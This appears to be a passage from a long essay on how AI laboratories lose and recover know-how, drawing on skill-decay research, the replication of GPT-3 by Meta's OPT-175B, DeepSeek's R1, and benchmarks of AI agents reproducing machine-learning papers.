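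The two-to-one ratio may not apply elsewhere. Paramedics change jobs often, and dispatchers send whichever crew is nearest, so a company has little chance to offset one person's weakness with a colleague's strength. But the ratio suggests that an organisation worried about forgetting should first try to keep its people. An AI laboratory that paused its training runs but kept its team might lose far less than one would expect from the shipyard figures.

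Forgetting also varies between kinds of work. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting reduced the gains. By contrast, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found "virtually no depreciation" in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm, where people learned faster as they gained experience. Design work is more like research than manufacturing is, but the study covered only one firm, which presumably kept designing throughout.

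### How quickly individuals lose a skill

The best-known summary of individual skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes how they combined 189 results from 53 articles that had tested people before and after a period without practice. To compare different tasks, they measured each loss in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people's scores vary. People tested within a day had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), while those tested after more than a year had lost 1.40. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.40 would drop an average trainee to a score that about 92 percent of the group had beaten when training ended.

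The one-year figure is less reliable than its wide use suggests. Half of the 189 results came from gaps of a week or less, and only about four (2 percent) came from gaps of more than a year. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues covered only job-related training. It found smaller losses, about 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months, and had no results for longer gaps.

Arthur and colleagues also found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), which models how relying on tools affects competence, fitted curves to their results and obtained half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. The fitted curves level off, so each half-life is the time it takes to reach half of the eventual loss, not to lose half of the skill.

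The contrast between physical and cognitive skill is also confounded with how researchers scored the tasks. In the 1998 results, people lost about 1.02 standard deviations on tasks scored for accuracy but only 0.33 on tasks scored for speed. Tatel warns against comparing the two directly, since people can usually be more accurate by slowing down. Someone who works cautiously after returning to a task may appear to have kept their accuracy and lost their speed. David and Brachet cite an earlier study that found speed fades more than accuracy.

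The largest update is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports and included many more long gaps. It found that losses grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measured accuracy, and by 0.06 when they measured speed. The accuracy loss is just under one standard deviation a year, well below the 1998 estimate. People had lost half of their original gains from training after about six and a half months for accuracy and thirteen for speed. However, the analysis included only skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly someone would lose the ability to plan an experiment.

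Learning something once and rarely using it can have serious consequences. Tatel mentions a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in these skills.

Charles Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports a laboratory experiment in which 35 paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then returned up to 114 days later. Together, the amount each person had learned and the time they had been away explained 71 percent of the variation in how much they forgot. How quickly they had learned made no difference.

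### Relearning

People usually recover a skill faster than they first acquired it. Some of the earliest evidence comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Edgar Swift, in a study published in 1906, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another group learned to type over five months of daily practice, and one member tested himself 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over eighty. According to Tatel, people in these studies and similar ones on juggling started below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it.

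Experiments with one or two enthusiastic subjects can't show how large the saving usually is, and the saving isn't guaranteed. Tatel also cites research on tank crews which found that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore their skills. Relearning also makes the original loss harder to measure, because people improve during the test. A score averaged over a whole afternoon may hide a very poor first attempt, which is the one that matters in an emergency.

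The formula for a company's experience does not account for relearning. Each new aircraft adds one unit to the stock of experience, whether its builders are beginners or returning veterans. That is reasonable if the plant has to hire a new workforce, as Y-12 largely did for Fogbank, but it underestimates how quickly the plant will recover if the old workforce returns. Production could recover very differently after two pauses with the same λ if the team stayed together during one and everyone left during the other.

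### Why AI research has no λ yet

These estimates depend on a plant repeatedly making nearly the same product. An AI laboratory trains a small number of large models, each deliberately different from the last. It has no obvious equivalent of hours per aircraft, so an economist could not simply put its records into the formula, and borrowing the λ of 0.96 that fits an airliner would be guesswork.

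AI laboratories also don't look much like the places where economists have found forgetting. Benkard noted that shipyards, aircraft plants and service franchises all have high turnover and rely heavily on labour and on what individual workers learn. An AI laboratory is in some ways closer to a semiconductor plant, because much of what its engineers learn becomes part of the process. Once someone has fixed a fault in the training code, the fix keeps working after they have forgotten why it was necessary. According to kingcnut, Hidalgo similarly argues that knowledge built into technology lasts longer than knowledge in people, but that technology cannot respond to a new problem. The laboratory's results could therefore hold up well for some time while its staff became less able to repair or change the code that produced them.

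The studies of individuals are also an imperfect guide to AI researchers, because many of their subjects learned a task in hours or days and then stopped completely. Researchers have years of practice, and during a pause most would go on writing code and running smaller experiments, so they would probably forget more slowly than the averages suggest. But the rarest skills, such as rescuing a very large training run, might get no practice at all.

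Methods also become obsolete quickly in machine learning, so some of what researchers forget has no further use. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists obsolete technology alongside departing staff and lost records as reasons why knowledge may not persist, and the formula doesn't separate these causes. A λ of 0.9 could describe a laboratory that is losing valuable skills or one that is discarding methods it has replaced. David and Brachet point out that turnover does less harm when technology changes, because the people who leave take outdated experience with them. But a laboratory that rolled back to an older model might again need the methods that went with it, and the people who had used them most would have had the longest time to forget.

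## Language models rebuilt by teams that lacked the original staff

AI laboratories don't keep the labour records an economist would need to estimate λ, but they copy one another's models, often without the original team's help. These attempts can be judged like the efforts to copy the American bomb, by comparing the time and money spent on the copy with what the original took.

The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The paper gave the model's dimensions, main settings and sources of training data. OpenAI sold access to the model but did not release the weights or the training software. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a model of the same size meant to match GPT-3's performance.

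### A copy that cost less than the original

Ben Cottier compared the two projects in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the American research organisation Rethink Priorities. The costs below are his estimates, with 90 percent confidence ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
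| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total computing cost, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

Most of the saving that makes Meta's job seem easier came from better hardware. Its chips could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, for a similar rental price. Cottier had no records of failed experiments, so the totals can't be used to tell which team wasted more on them. He assumed that each project used about three times as much computing as its final run. Meta's own rough estimate was lower. In *OPT*, the paper that introduced the model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) calculated that preliminary work and downtime about doubled the run's carbon emissions.

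Meta announced its replication 23 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but it spent less than three of those months on the project, so the gap is a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had begun working on large models before GPT-3 appeared, and had a better one within seven months of its release. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but were held back because they had not realised how useful such models would be. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up its imitators, much as the bombing of Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb programme.

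Meta's team was also experienced. The company had already released a conventional language model with 13 billion weights and another, with a different design, that had 1.1 trillion. Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, had earlier worked at OpenAI on a system that played the video game Dota 2. The case therefore shows what skilled people in the field could do without the GPT-3 team's help, but not how newcomers would have managed.

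### Exchanging skill for computing power

Rethink Priorities ranked access to computing power as the largest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and expertise as the second largest. For an average project, Cottier estimated that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Skill can still matter when salaries are a small part of the budget, because a few people can be hard to replace. Cottier acknowledged that his figure left out the cost of finding them.

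He also made a simple model of how far money can replace skill:

Q = (B / C) × U / (K × D)

Q is the amount of computing in the final training run, B is the computing budget, and C is the list price of renting one unit of computing. U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is the project's total computing divided by Q, so a team that needs few experiments has a low K. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays.

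A team could replicate GPT-3 for $1 million at 2022 prices if it ran its chips at half their theoretical speed, used no more than half its computing on preliminary work, and owned its hardware, which Cottier assumed would cut the price by 70 percent. He thought only the top AI laboratories could do this. With $10 million, a team could run its chips at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, use four-fifths of its computing on preliminary work, and rent hardware at an ordinary discount. Four people with a combined two years of full-time experience in training models with at least a billion weights might then be enough.

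Much of the difference between these teams comes from D, which depends more on wealth than on skill. Without D, U / K is 0.25 for the skilled team and 0.06 for the less experienced team, so the less experienced team would need about four times as much computing to get the same result. That gives a rough idea of how much difference the missing know-how might make, but Cottier chose the inputs by judgement and called the model flawed. The model also assumes that the team eventually succeeds.

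The greatest uncertainty is how much computing a team needs for preliminary work. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much computing for its investigations as for the final run. By contrast, EleutherAI, an independent research collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3, built a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and used only a third of its computing on preliminary work. Stella Biderman, one of the model's developers, said the team had learned a lot from training similar models and had probably been a bit lucky. Practice on smaller models can evidently save a great deal of computing, although EleutherAI never built a model as large as GPT-3.

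### What went wrong at Meta

Meta also released its engineers' daily log of the OPT-175B run, which is 114 pages long, according to Lockwood. Lockwood calculated from Meta's figures that the chips had done about 33 days' worth of useful computing. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, so the chips were doing useful work only 52 to 59 percent of the time.

During training, software computes a gradient, a set of proposed changes to the model's weights. The learning rate sets the size of the changes, and engineers can also limit the size of the gradient itself, which is called clipping. Meta's software stored many numbers in a 16-bit format that rounds very small values to zero. To prevent this, it multiplied the model's error by a large number, called the loss scale, before computing the gradient, and adjusted the loss scale automatically during training.

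Zhang and colleagues described the main incidents and the changes they tried.

| Problem or experiment | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures | Paused the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, with over 100 machines taken out |
| The model's error rose and did not recover | Lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint | Training recovered and continued |
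| Instability early in the run | Tightened the limit on gradients from 1.0 to 0.3 | Training became more stable |
| Search for a better remedy | Replaced AdamW, the usual method of updating weights, with a simpler one | Progress soon stalled, so the team switched back |
| Search for a better remedy | Reset the loss scale | This fixed some failures but not others |
| Search for a better remedy | Installed a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's public training code | Training became faster, and the network's internal signals less extreme |

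Choosing which earlier checkpoint to restart from required judgement, because one saved too late would already contain the fault. Meta's engineers noticed that when the training loss diverged, the loss scale fell towards zero and the activations in the model's last layer grew sharply. They therefore looked for checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. They worked out this rule from failures during an expensive run, and it is now published.

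Before the main run, the OPT-175B team also left out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, because these had caused sudden jumps in the gradients of a model with only 1.3 billion weights. But the abstract of a talk about OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, listed the difficulty of transferring results from small experiments as one of its topics.

On the forum Hacker News, nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce" because it contained tricks that people rarely publish. Another reader pointed to an entry about the cloud provider accidentally deleting the team's entire cluster of machines. Learning to recover from that expensive mishap is ordinary systems engineering and has little to do with language models.

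Zhang and colleagues suggested that earlier papers had left out such details because testing whether each mid-run change had helped would mean repeating the run without it, which would be far too expensive. A team can therefore finish a successful model without knowing which of its interventions were necessary, an example of what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also warned that the OPT paper might omit details they considered standard practice or had overlooked, and told readers to treat the code as the "final source of truth".

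The logbook shows what Meta's engineers had to find out for themselves, but not how much of it OpenAI's engineers already knew. The GPT-3 team may have had different or fewer problems on its own machines. Meta may also have lost some time by departing from instructions that were already explicit. Its largest model had a peak learning rate of 0.00012, twice the value that OpenAI had published for GPT-3, and the main remedy for instability was to lower the learning rate.

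### Other teams with the same problem

*GLM-130B* (2022), a paper on a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua University, reports unstable training runs like Meta's and compares how different teams dealt with them. Meta adjusted settings by hand for OPT-175B. The international collaboration that built BLOOM, a model of 176 billion weights, added a processing step near the model's input, which made training more stable but the model somewhat worse. The Tsinghua team instead reduced the gradient for that part of the model. The paper lists GPT-3's method as "undisclosed". The three teams' different remedies suggest that they were reinventing a skill more than recovering OpenAI's version of it.

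Google also had trouble, despite having far more experience and computing power than most of its competitors. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a model for financial text, reports that the error spiked about 20 times during the training of Google's PaLM, even though engineers had limited the gradients. They restarted from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, which worked but did not reflect a deep understanding of the problem. The whole field seems to have lacked a reliable way to prevent instability in 2022, so another laboratory's staff could not have taught Meta how to avoid all of its difficulties.

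According to the engineering guide *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the BLOOM developers' early experiments with a model of 104 billion weights kept failing within the first few thousand steps. They eventually traced the fault to the setting for how widely the starting weights vary. Megatron's default of 0.02 was far too large for their model. Meta's team used 0.006, from an example script for GPT-3 in the same public code. Both teams therefore had access to the right value, but BLOOM's developers did not know which of the many settings mattered. Braginsky's readers had similarly overlooked the short loop in his drawing.

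Public software had already removed many other difficulties. OpenAI did not release its training software, but Nvidia's researchers published Megatron, along with a paper explaining how to divide a very large model among thousands of chips. OPT-175B, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all relied on it. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, said that a high-school student with enough money could do the same using Megatron. Sid Black, the main developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, was glad to have such tools but found them frustrating and time-consuming to adapt. Teams using them no longer needed to know how to write a training system from scratch, but they still needed to know how to make one work for a new model.

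By 2023, newcomers could avoid some of the problems that had kept Meta's engineers on call during the OPT run. *FLM-101B* (2023) reports training a model of 101 billion weights on a budget of $100,000 with no instabilities. The team started with 16 billion weights and enlarged the model twice during training. They also used published theory to choose settings on small models that would still suit larger ones, and a different 16-bit number format that needs no loss scale. Within two years of the OPT run, another team had replaced much of its hand-adjustment with published methods, although a smooth run on a small budget doesn't make a model as good as GPT-3.

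### Was the copy any good?

How difficult GPT-3 was to copy depends partly on whether Meta's OPT-175B counts as a successful copy. Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested it on 16 standard language tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, results for both families of models varied too unpredictably to support a clear comparison. On one reading test, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service. They suspected that OpenAI had run the test differently. If so, the GPT-3 paper also did not fully explain how to measure the result.

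Yang, an applied scientist at Amazon, judged the copies more harshly in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* Yang counted a model as a failure if it was at least as large as GPT-3 but did not match the scores in the original paper. By that standard, both OPT-175B and BLOOM had failed "to some extent". Users also complained that OPT-175B was worse in practice than its scores suggested. Cottier later said he would probably not have called OPT-175B a successful replication if he were starting his study again. If he was right, his figures are for an approximate copy, and a true equivalent might have cost more.

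In the slides *GPT-3/ChatGPT*, Yang attributes part of the shortfall to data. GPT-3's developers had used a classifier, a program that sorts good text from bad, to remove low-quality pages, while the OPT and BLOOM teams had not. But OpenAI had described this filter in its paper, so the idea was explicit, even if the judgement of how strictly to filter was not. Yang also lists the changes made during training as a possible cause. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed without training the model again, so the difference in quality does not measure how much tacit knowledge was missing.

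Meta fell well short again the following year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, compared models on the average of four tests, scaled so that the best result of the period was 100. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 86. Meta's staff had another year's experience, but the new model was also nearly six times as large. The improvement could have come from the added experience, the larger model or better data.

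Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, which shows even more clearly that money and previous success don't guarantee a good model. Meta did not publish a logbook for it like the one for OPT, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team lacked a skill, made poor design choices or was badly managed. Fogbank presents much the same difficulty.

### DeepSeek's R1

A more recent copying effort seemed to go much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives rewards for good ones, and showed that results improved with more training and more time to work on each answer. But it did not publish its detailed method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company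 DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model, with its weights and a paper describing the method.

One explanation is that DeepSeek's staff already had most of the necessary skill. A month before releasing R1, its answer to o1, the company had released V3, the general model on which it built R1. SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1, almost the same as the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning before OpenAI's announcement, in which case it needed more than four months.

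Published research could also explain some of the speed. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and many groups had written about training language models to reason in steps. They then learned from OpenAI's announcement which approach was worth a large investment.

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which can give it some of the stronger model's abilities even if the developer doesn't know how the stronger model's makers produced them. OpenAI limited what others could learn this way by hiding o1's reasoning, but o1's final answers and the full outputs of older models were still available. The release dates can't show how much distillation contributed, and DeepSeek's staff could be highly skilled even if they used it. If a laboratory withdrew its models in a rollback, it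 could distil them only from outputs it had saved.

### How far open models are behind

Since R1, many companies have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these usually come from different laboratories than the leading closed models, so the gap between the two groups roughly measures how quickly outsiders can catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single index of ability. On that index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the leading closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

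The gap between open and closed models looks larger on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. Developers can adjust a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, the qualities that are harder to copy are the ones that standard tests measure least well.

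Even ten months is short compared with the years of work that other countries still faced once they had plans for the atomic bomb. 4o4-ai also quotes Lambert, who was surprised that the closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their makers had for training and research. Having less computing power should have left the open laboratories behind even if they knew everything their competitors knew. Missing tacit knowledge therefore can't be holding these experienced teams back much, unless some other advantage makes up for it.

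Outsiders can read papers, hire people from their rivals and train on the outputs of stronger models, so a short gap between the original model and a rebuilt one doesn't show that the second team could have done the work alone. The length of the gap is also uncertain, because a laboratory may finish a model long before anyone else sees it. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months, and that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, the first model to surpass GPT-3, by nine months.

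The comparison also leaves out teams that never built a model comparable to GPT-3. Rethink Priorities found no publicly known model of that kind built by a university, a very small company or an independent group working alone in the two years after GPT-3's publication. These groups lacked both money and experience, so their absence can't show which mattered more. But it does mean the figure of a few months applies only to organisations that were already good at training large models.

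A wider gap between open and closed models would not necessarily mean that tacit knowledge had become more important. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A competitor that fully understood this method might still be unable to match the results because it had fewer users to learn from.

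## What research papers leave out and how much AI agents can recover

The copies of GPT-3 and o1 don't show how much each source of help contributed. AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision, allow a more controlled test. The experimenter chooses what the agent can read, then checks whether its program reproduces the published result. The control is imperfect because the model already learned a lot about machine learning in training, though human researchers also draw on their education.

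Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, used such agents to make tacit knowledge measurable. Their system, PaperRepro, reads a machine-learning paper and tries to write a program that performs as well as the authors' own. Researchers write papers mainly for their peers and routinely omit details a programmer would need, so PaperRepro has to work these out from other evidence.

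### Tacit knowledge as a set of missing decisions

Anyone reproducing a paper has to make many small decisions, such as how to prepare the data and how quickly the model should learn. Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit if an AI agent cannot make it correctly from the paper alone but can with more resources. They define four levels of resources, each including everything in the level before, and use Collins's names for the knowledge that becomes recoverable.

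| Level | What the agent can use | What it can newly recover |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | The paper | Explicit knowledge only |
| R₁ | Also the text and code of papers that it cites | Relational tacit knowledge |
| R₂ | Also feedback from running its own program: logs, error messages and scores | Somatic tacit knowledge |
| R₃ | Also papers and code from the wider research community, with feedback from reproducing them | Collective tacit knowledge |

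In symbols, if Φ is the set of decisions needed to reproduce a paper, its tacit knowledge K is

K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

Here R ⊢ φ means that the agent can correctly determine the decision φ from the resources R, and ⊬ means that it cannot.

PGL, a method for recommending products, shows how related code can settle a decision. It needs a network that links each product to the ones most like it, and PaperRepro found two ways to build one in the code of earlier papers. FREEDOM's code built the network once and left it fixed, while LATTICE's kept changing it during training. PaperRepro scores each candidate by the relevance of the earlier paper, plus a bonus of 0.15 for code it can reuse unchanged. FREEDOM's version scored 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and LATTICE's, which needed changes, scored 0.37. PaperRepro therefore chose the fixed network, which the original PGL also used.

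Other decisions become clear only when the program runs. Li and colleagues include training schedules and the handling of numerical errors among these. Suppose a paper gives a learning rate but doesn't mention that the authors raised it gradually over the first thousand steps. If an agent started at the full rate, the model's error might rise sharply. The agent could then try a gradual start and get a score close to the published one.

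Habits that a whole field shares are harder to spot, because no single paper or program shows that they are shared. PaperRepro groups papers with similar code, reproduces the papers in each group, and notes any practice that recurs in at least half of them and reliably improves results on a separate set. For recommendation systems that use pictures and text, the first round of notes contained basic programming rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device. The second round added training tricks, including normalising the product network, which means rescaling its links so that heavily connected products don't dominate. An agent can then try normalisation by default, even when the paper it is working from never mentions it.

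### The test on forty papers

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers, covering ten tasks in recommendation, time-series analysis and learning from networks. The notes on shared practice came from another 191 papers, mostly older. The main measure was the performance gap, the difference between the scores of the agent's program and the original program as a percentage of the higher score. If the original program scores 80 and the agent's scores 72, the gap is 10 percent. If the agent's program doesn't run, the gap is 100 percent.

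PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent. AutoReproduce, the strongest earlier system, also borrows code from cited papers, but its gap was about 35 percent. Two other systems built to reproduce papers averaged 53 and 58 percent, and two general-purpose coding agents averaged 66 and 80 percent. All of them used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences came from the sources each system used and how it organised the work. PaperRepro did best at long-term forecasting, with a gap of 3 percent, and worst at detecting anomalies in time series, with a gap of 25 percent.

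PaperRepro kept revising its code while comparing its scores with the published ones, so it could have reached the right score by a different method from the paper's. To check for this, experts rated how faithfully and completely each program followed its paper. PaperRepro averaged 8.5 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.2, so most of the improvement seems to have been real.

Li and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the average performance gap for two of the three fields.

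| Version of PaperRepro | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without code from related papers | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without notes on shared practice | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the program mattered most, much as trial and error did for the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists. But programmers make mistakes even with complete instructions, and an agent can't find its mistakes without running its code. Some of the damage from removing feedback therefore came from ordinary bugs, so the figure overstates how much somatic knowledge the papers had left out.

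Without the notes on shared practice, PaperRepro would have lost its lead over AutoReproduce, its closest rival, and done slightly worse in both fields. Code from related papers made the smallest difference, even though more than 70 percent of PaperRepro's first drafts came from it, perhaps because the agent could write much of the same code itself and correct it by testing. The effects overlap, so the total can't be divided among the kinds of knowledge.

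Failing to select relevant papers did more harm than having no related code. Li and colleagues explain that all the later steps depend on this selection. A laboratory with a huge archive might have a similar problem if everyone who knew which parts mattered had left.

### Whether recoverable knowledge is tacit

Collins would probably object to some of these labels. He held that nobody can foresee how to spell out collective knowledge, yet PaperRepro stores it as written entries, each with a condition, an action and a reason. The entries also improved the results of other language models by 9 to 13 percent on average, even when a smaller model had produced them. Knowledge that other models can use in written form looks more like Collins's relational kind, which people could have written down but didn't. "Somatic" is also a loose label, since the agent has no body, though like a cyclist it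 has to learn by trying.

Chuma and colleagues distinguish tacit knowledge that a suitable question can bring out from tacit knowledge that is lost when someone tries to state it, as when a pianist attends to their fingers. PaperRepro can find only the first kind, because a decision counts as tacit only if the agent eventually gets it right. This excludes any detail the agent gets wrong at all four levels. Some of the remaining 10 percent gap may come from such details and some from plain mistakes, but the test can't separate them. It therefore measures how much missing knowledge an agent can recover rather than the total amount missing.

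That is still worth knowing, and the word "tacit" fits in the weaker sense of knowledge that nobody has put into words. Under this definition, what counts as tacit depends on the agent as well as the paper, since a newer model might fill a gap that an older one can't. A laboratory that rolled back to an earlier checkpoint could therefore find its records less complete in practice, even though the records hadn't changed.

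### Papers without their code

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests the same ability more broadly by having agents replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code without looking at the authors' versions, and supply a script that reproduced the results on a fresh machine. With help from the papers' authors, the team divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model judged whether each submission met them.

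The best agent in 2025 scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. The human score shows that replication is slow even for well-qualified people, but it is weak evidence that the papers lacked essential information, because two days may have been too short.

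PaperBench's setup is better evidence that papers leave out information. Each paper came with an addendum in which its authors clarified points that the text had left open. PaperBench therefore measures how hard replication is after the authors have answered some questions. They could not give this help if they were AI models that a laboratory had withdrawn.

Scores have since risen steeply on Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench in which a judge reads the code but nobody runs it. In August 2026 Qwen, the model-building team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported 93.0 percent for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The comparable score from 2025 is o1's 43.4 percent on Code-Dev, although a different model was the judge then. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's results on Code-Dev and on the full test.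 PaperRepro's gap grew to about 50 percent when it couldn't run its programs, so code that looks right to a judge may still be far from reproducing a result.

Partial credit can also make a replication seem more useful than it is. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to 93 tasks from several sciences. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 59 percent, but it scored above 90 percent on only 13 tasks. It scored 73 percent for modelling, which sets up the work, and 53 percent for validation, which covers the final checks. Results also varied by field, with models averaging 84 percent in computational materials science but 34 percent on a group of tasks about radio-frequency filters and related surfaces.

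Agents do much better when they have the original code. CORE-Bench tests whether they can install a paper's own software, run it and interpret the output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that the best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025, and that the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. CORE-Bench is the closer comparison for a laboratory that had kept its code after a rollback, and PaperBench for one that had deleted the code but kept the reports.

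The final jump on CORE-Bench came from better software around the model. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in the testers' setup, especially after the testers corrected some grading errors by hand. A laboratory that restored an old model but kept its newer tools might get more out of that model than it did the first time.

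### How much a good description helps

Every PaperBench agent receives a finished paper. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) varied the description and kept the task the same. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on one machine with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of their methods, including Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights, also work on much larger models.

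For each of 19 records, the experimenters gave an agent the previous record's code and asked it to match the next improvement. They scored it by the share of the improvement that it recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one 8 and the agent's time 9, the agent recovered half of the improvement.

Some agents got no hint, while others got pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a prose description, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini, generally the strongest model in the test, show how much the form of the description mattered. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search for a solution.

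| Description given to o3-mini | Average share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Prose | 16–26% |
| Imitation paper | 12–25% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The imitation papers were accurate (people had checked them against the real changes), but they helped o3-mini much less than an outline of the code did. Other models didn't follow this pattern. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and produced faulty programs. Both o3-mini and R1 also recovered slightly less when the experimenters added documentation for a recent software component that one record relied on.

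In the experiment most relevant to a rollback, o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier work. With all three descriptions, it recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, about 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the human contestants' code instead, it recovered 60 percent of the second. An accelerated run would also be a long series of improvements, each depending on the ones before. A team with a good description of every step could still fall behind quickly if it had to start each one from its own imperfect copy. Saved code from several stages would let it start afresh from a working version.

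These scores are from early 2025 models, and agents have improved considerably since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026. Current models would presumably recover much more of each speed record. But a high score would now be harder to interpret, because the record-setting programs have been public long enough that newer models may have trained on them.

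### Microsoft's account of a whole training run

Reproducing a small experiment is very different from repeating a frontier training run. In the PaperRepro study, each system had five attempts at a paper, with up to 50 rounds of work and a two-hour limit per attempt. Frontier teams can't afford to repeat their main run five times, so they have the least access to the kind of feedback that helped PaperRepro most. They also can't download their rivals' latest code. If an accelerated run produced methods unlike anything published, the only related code might be the laboratory's own.

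Detailed reports could make up for some of this, but the leading laboratories stopped publishing many of their methods around the time of GPT-4. Microsoft broke with that practice in 2026 by publishing a 109-page report on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. The following details come from a summary by Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

The report covers the whole process, from collecting web pages to the final training with rewards. Microsoft's own crawler gathered about 1.2 trillion pages, and the team threw most of them away. Code made up 54.6 percent of the final training mixture. The main run processed 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, on 8,192 chips over several months. Microsoft explains much more about how its team made such choices than OpenAI did for GPT-3.

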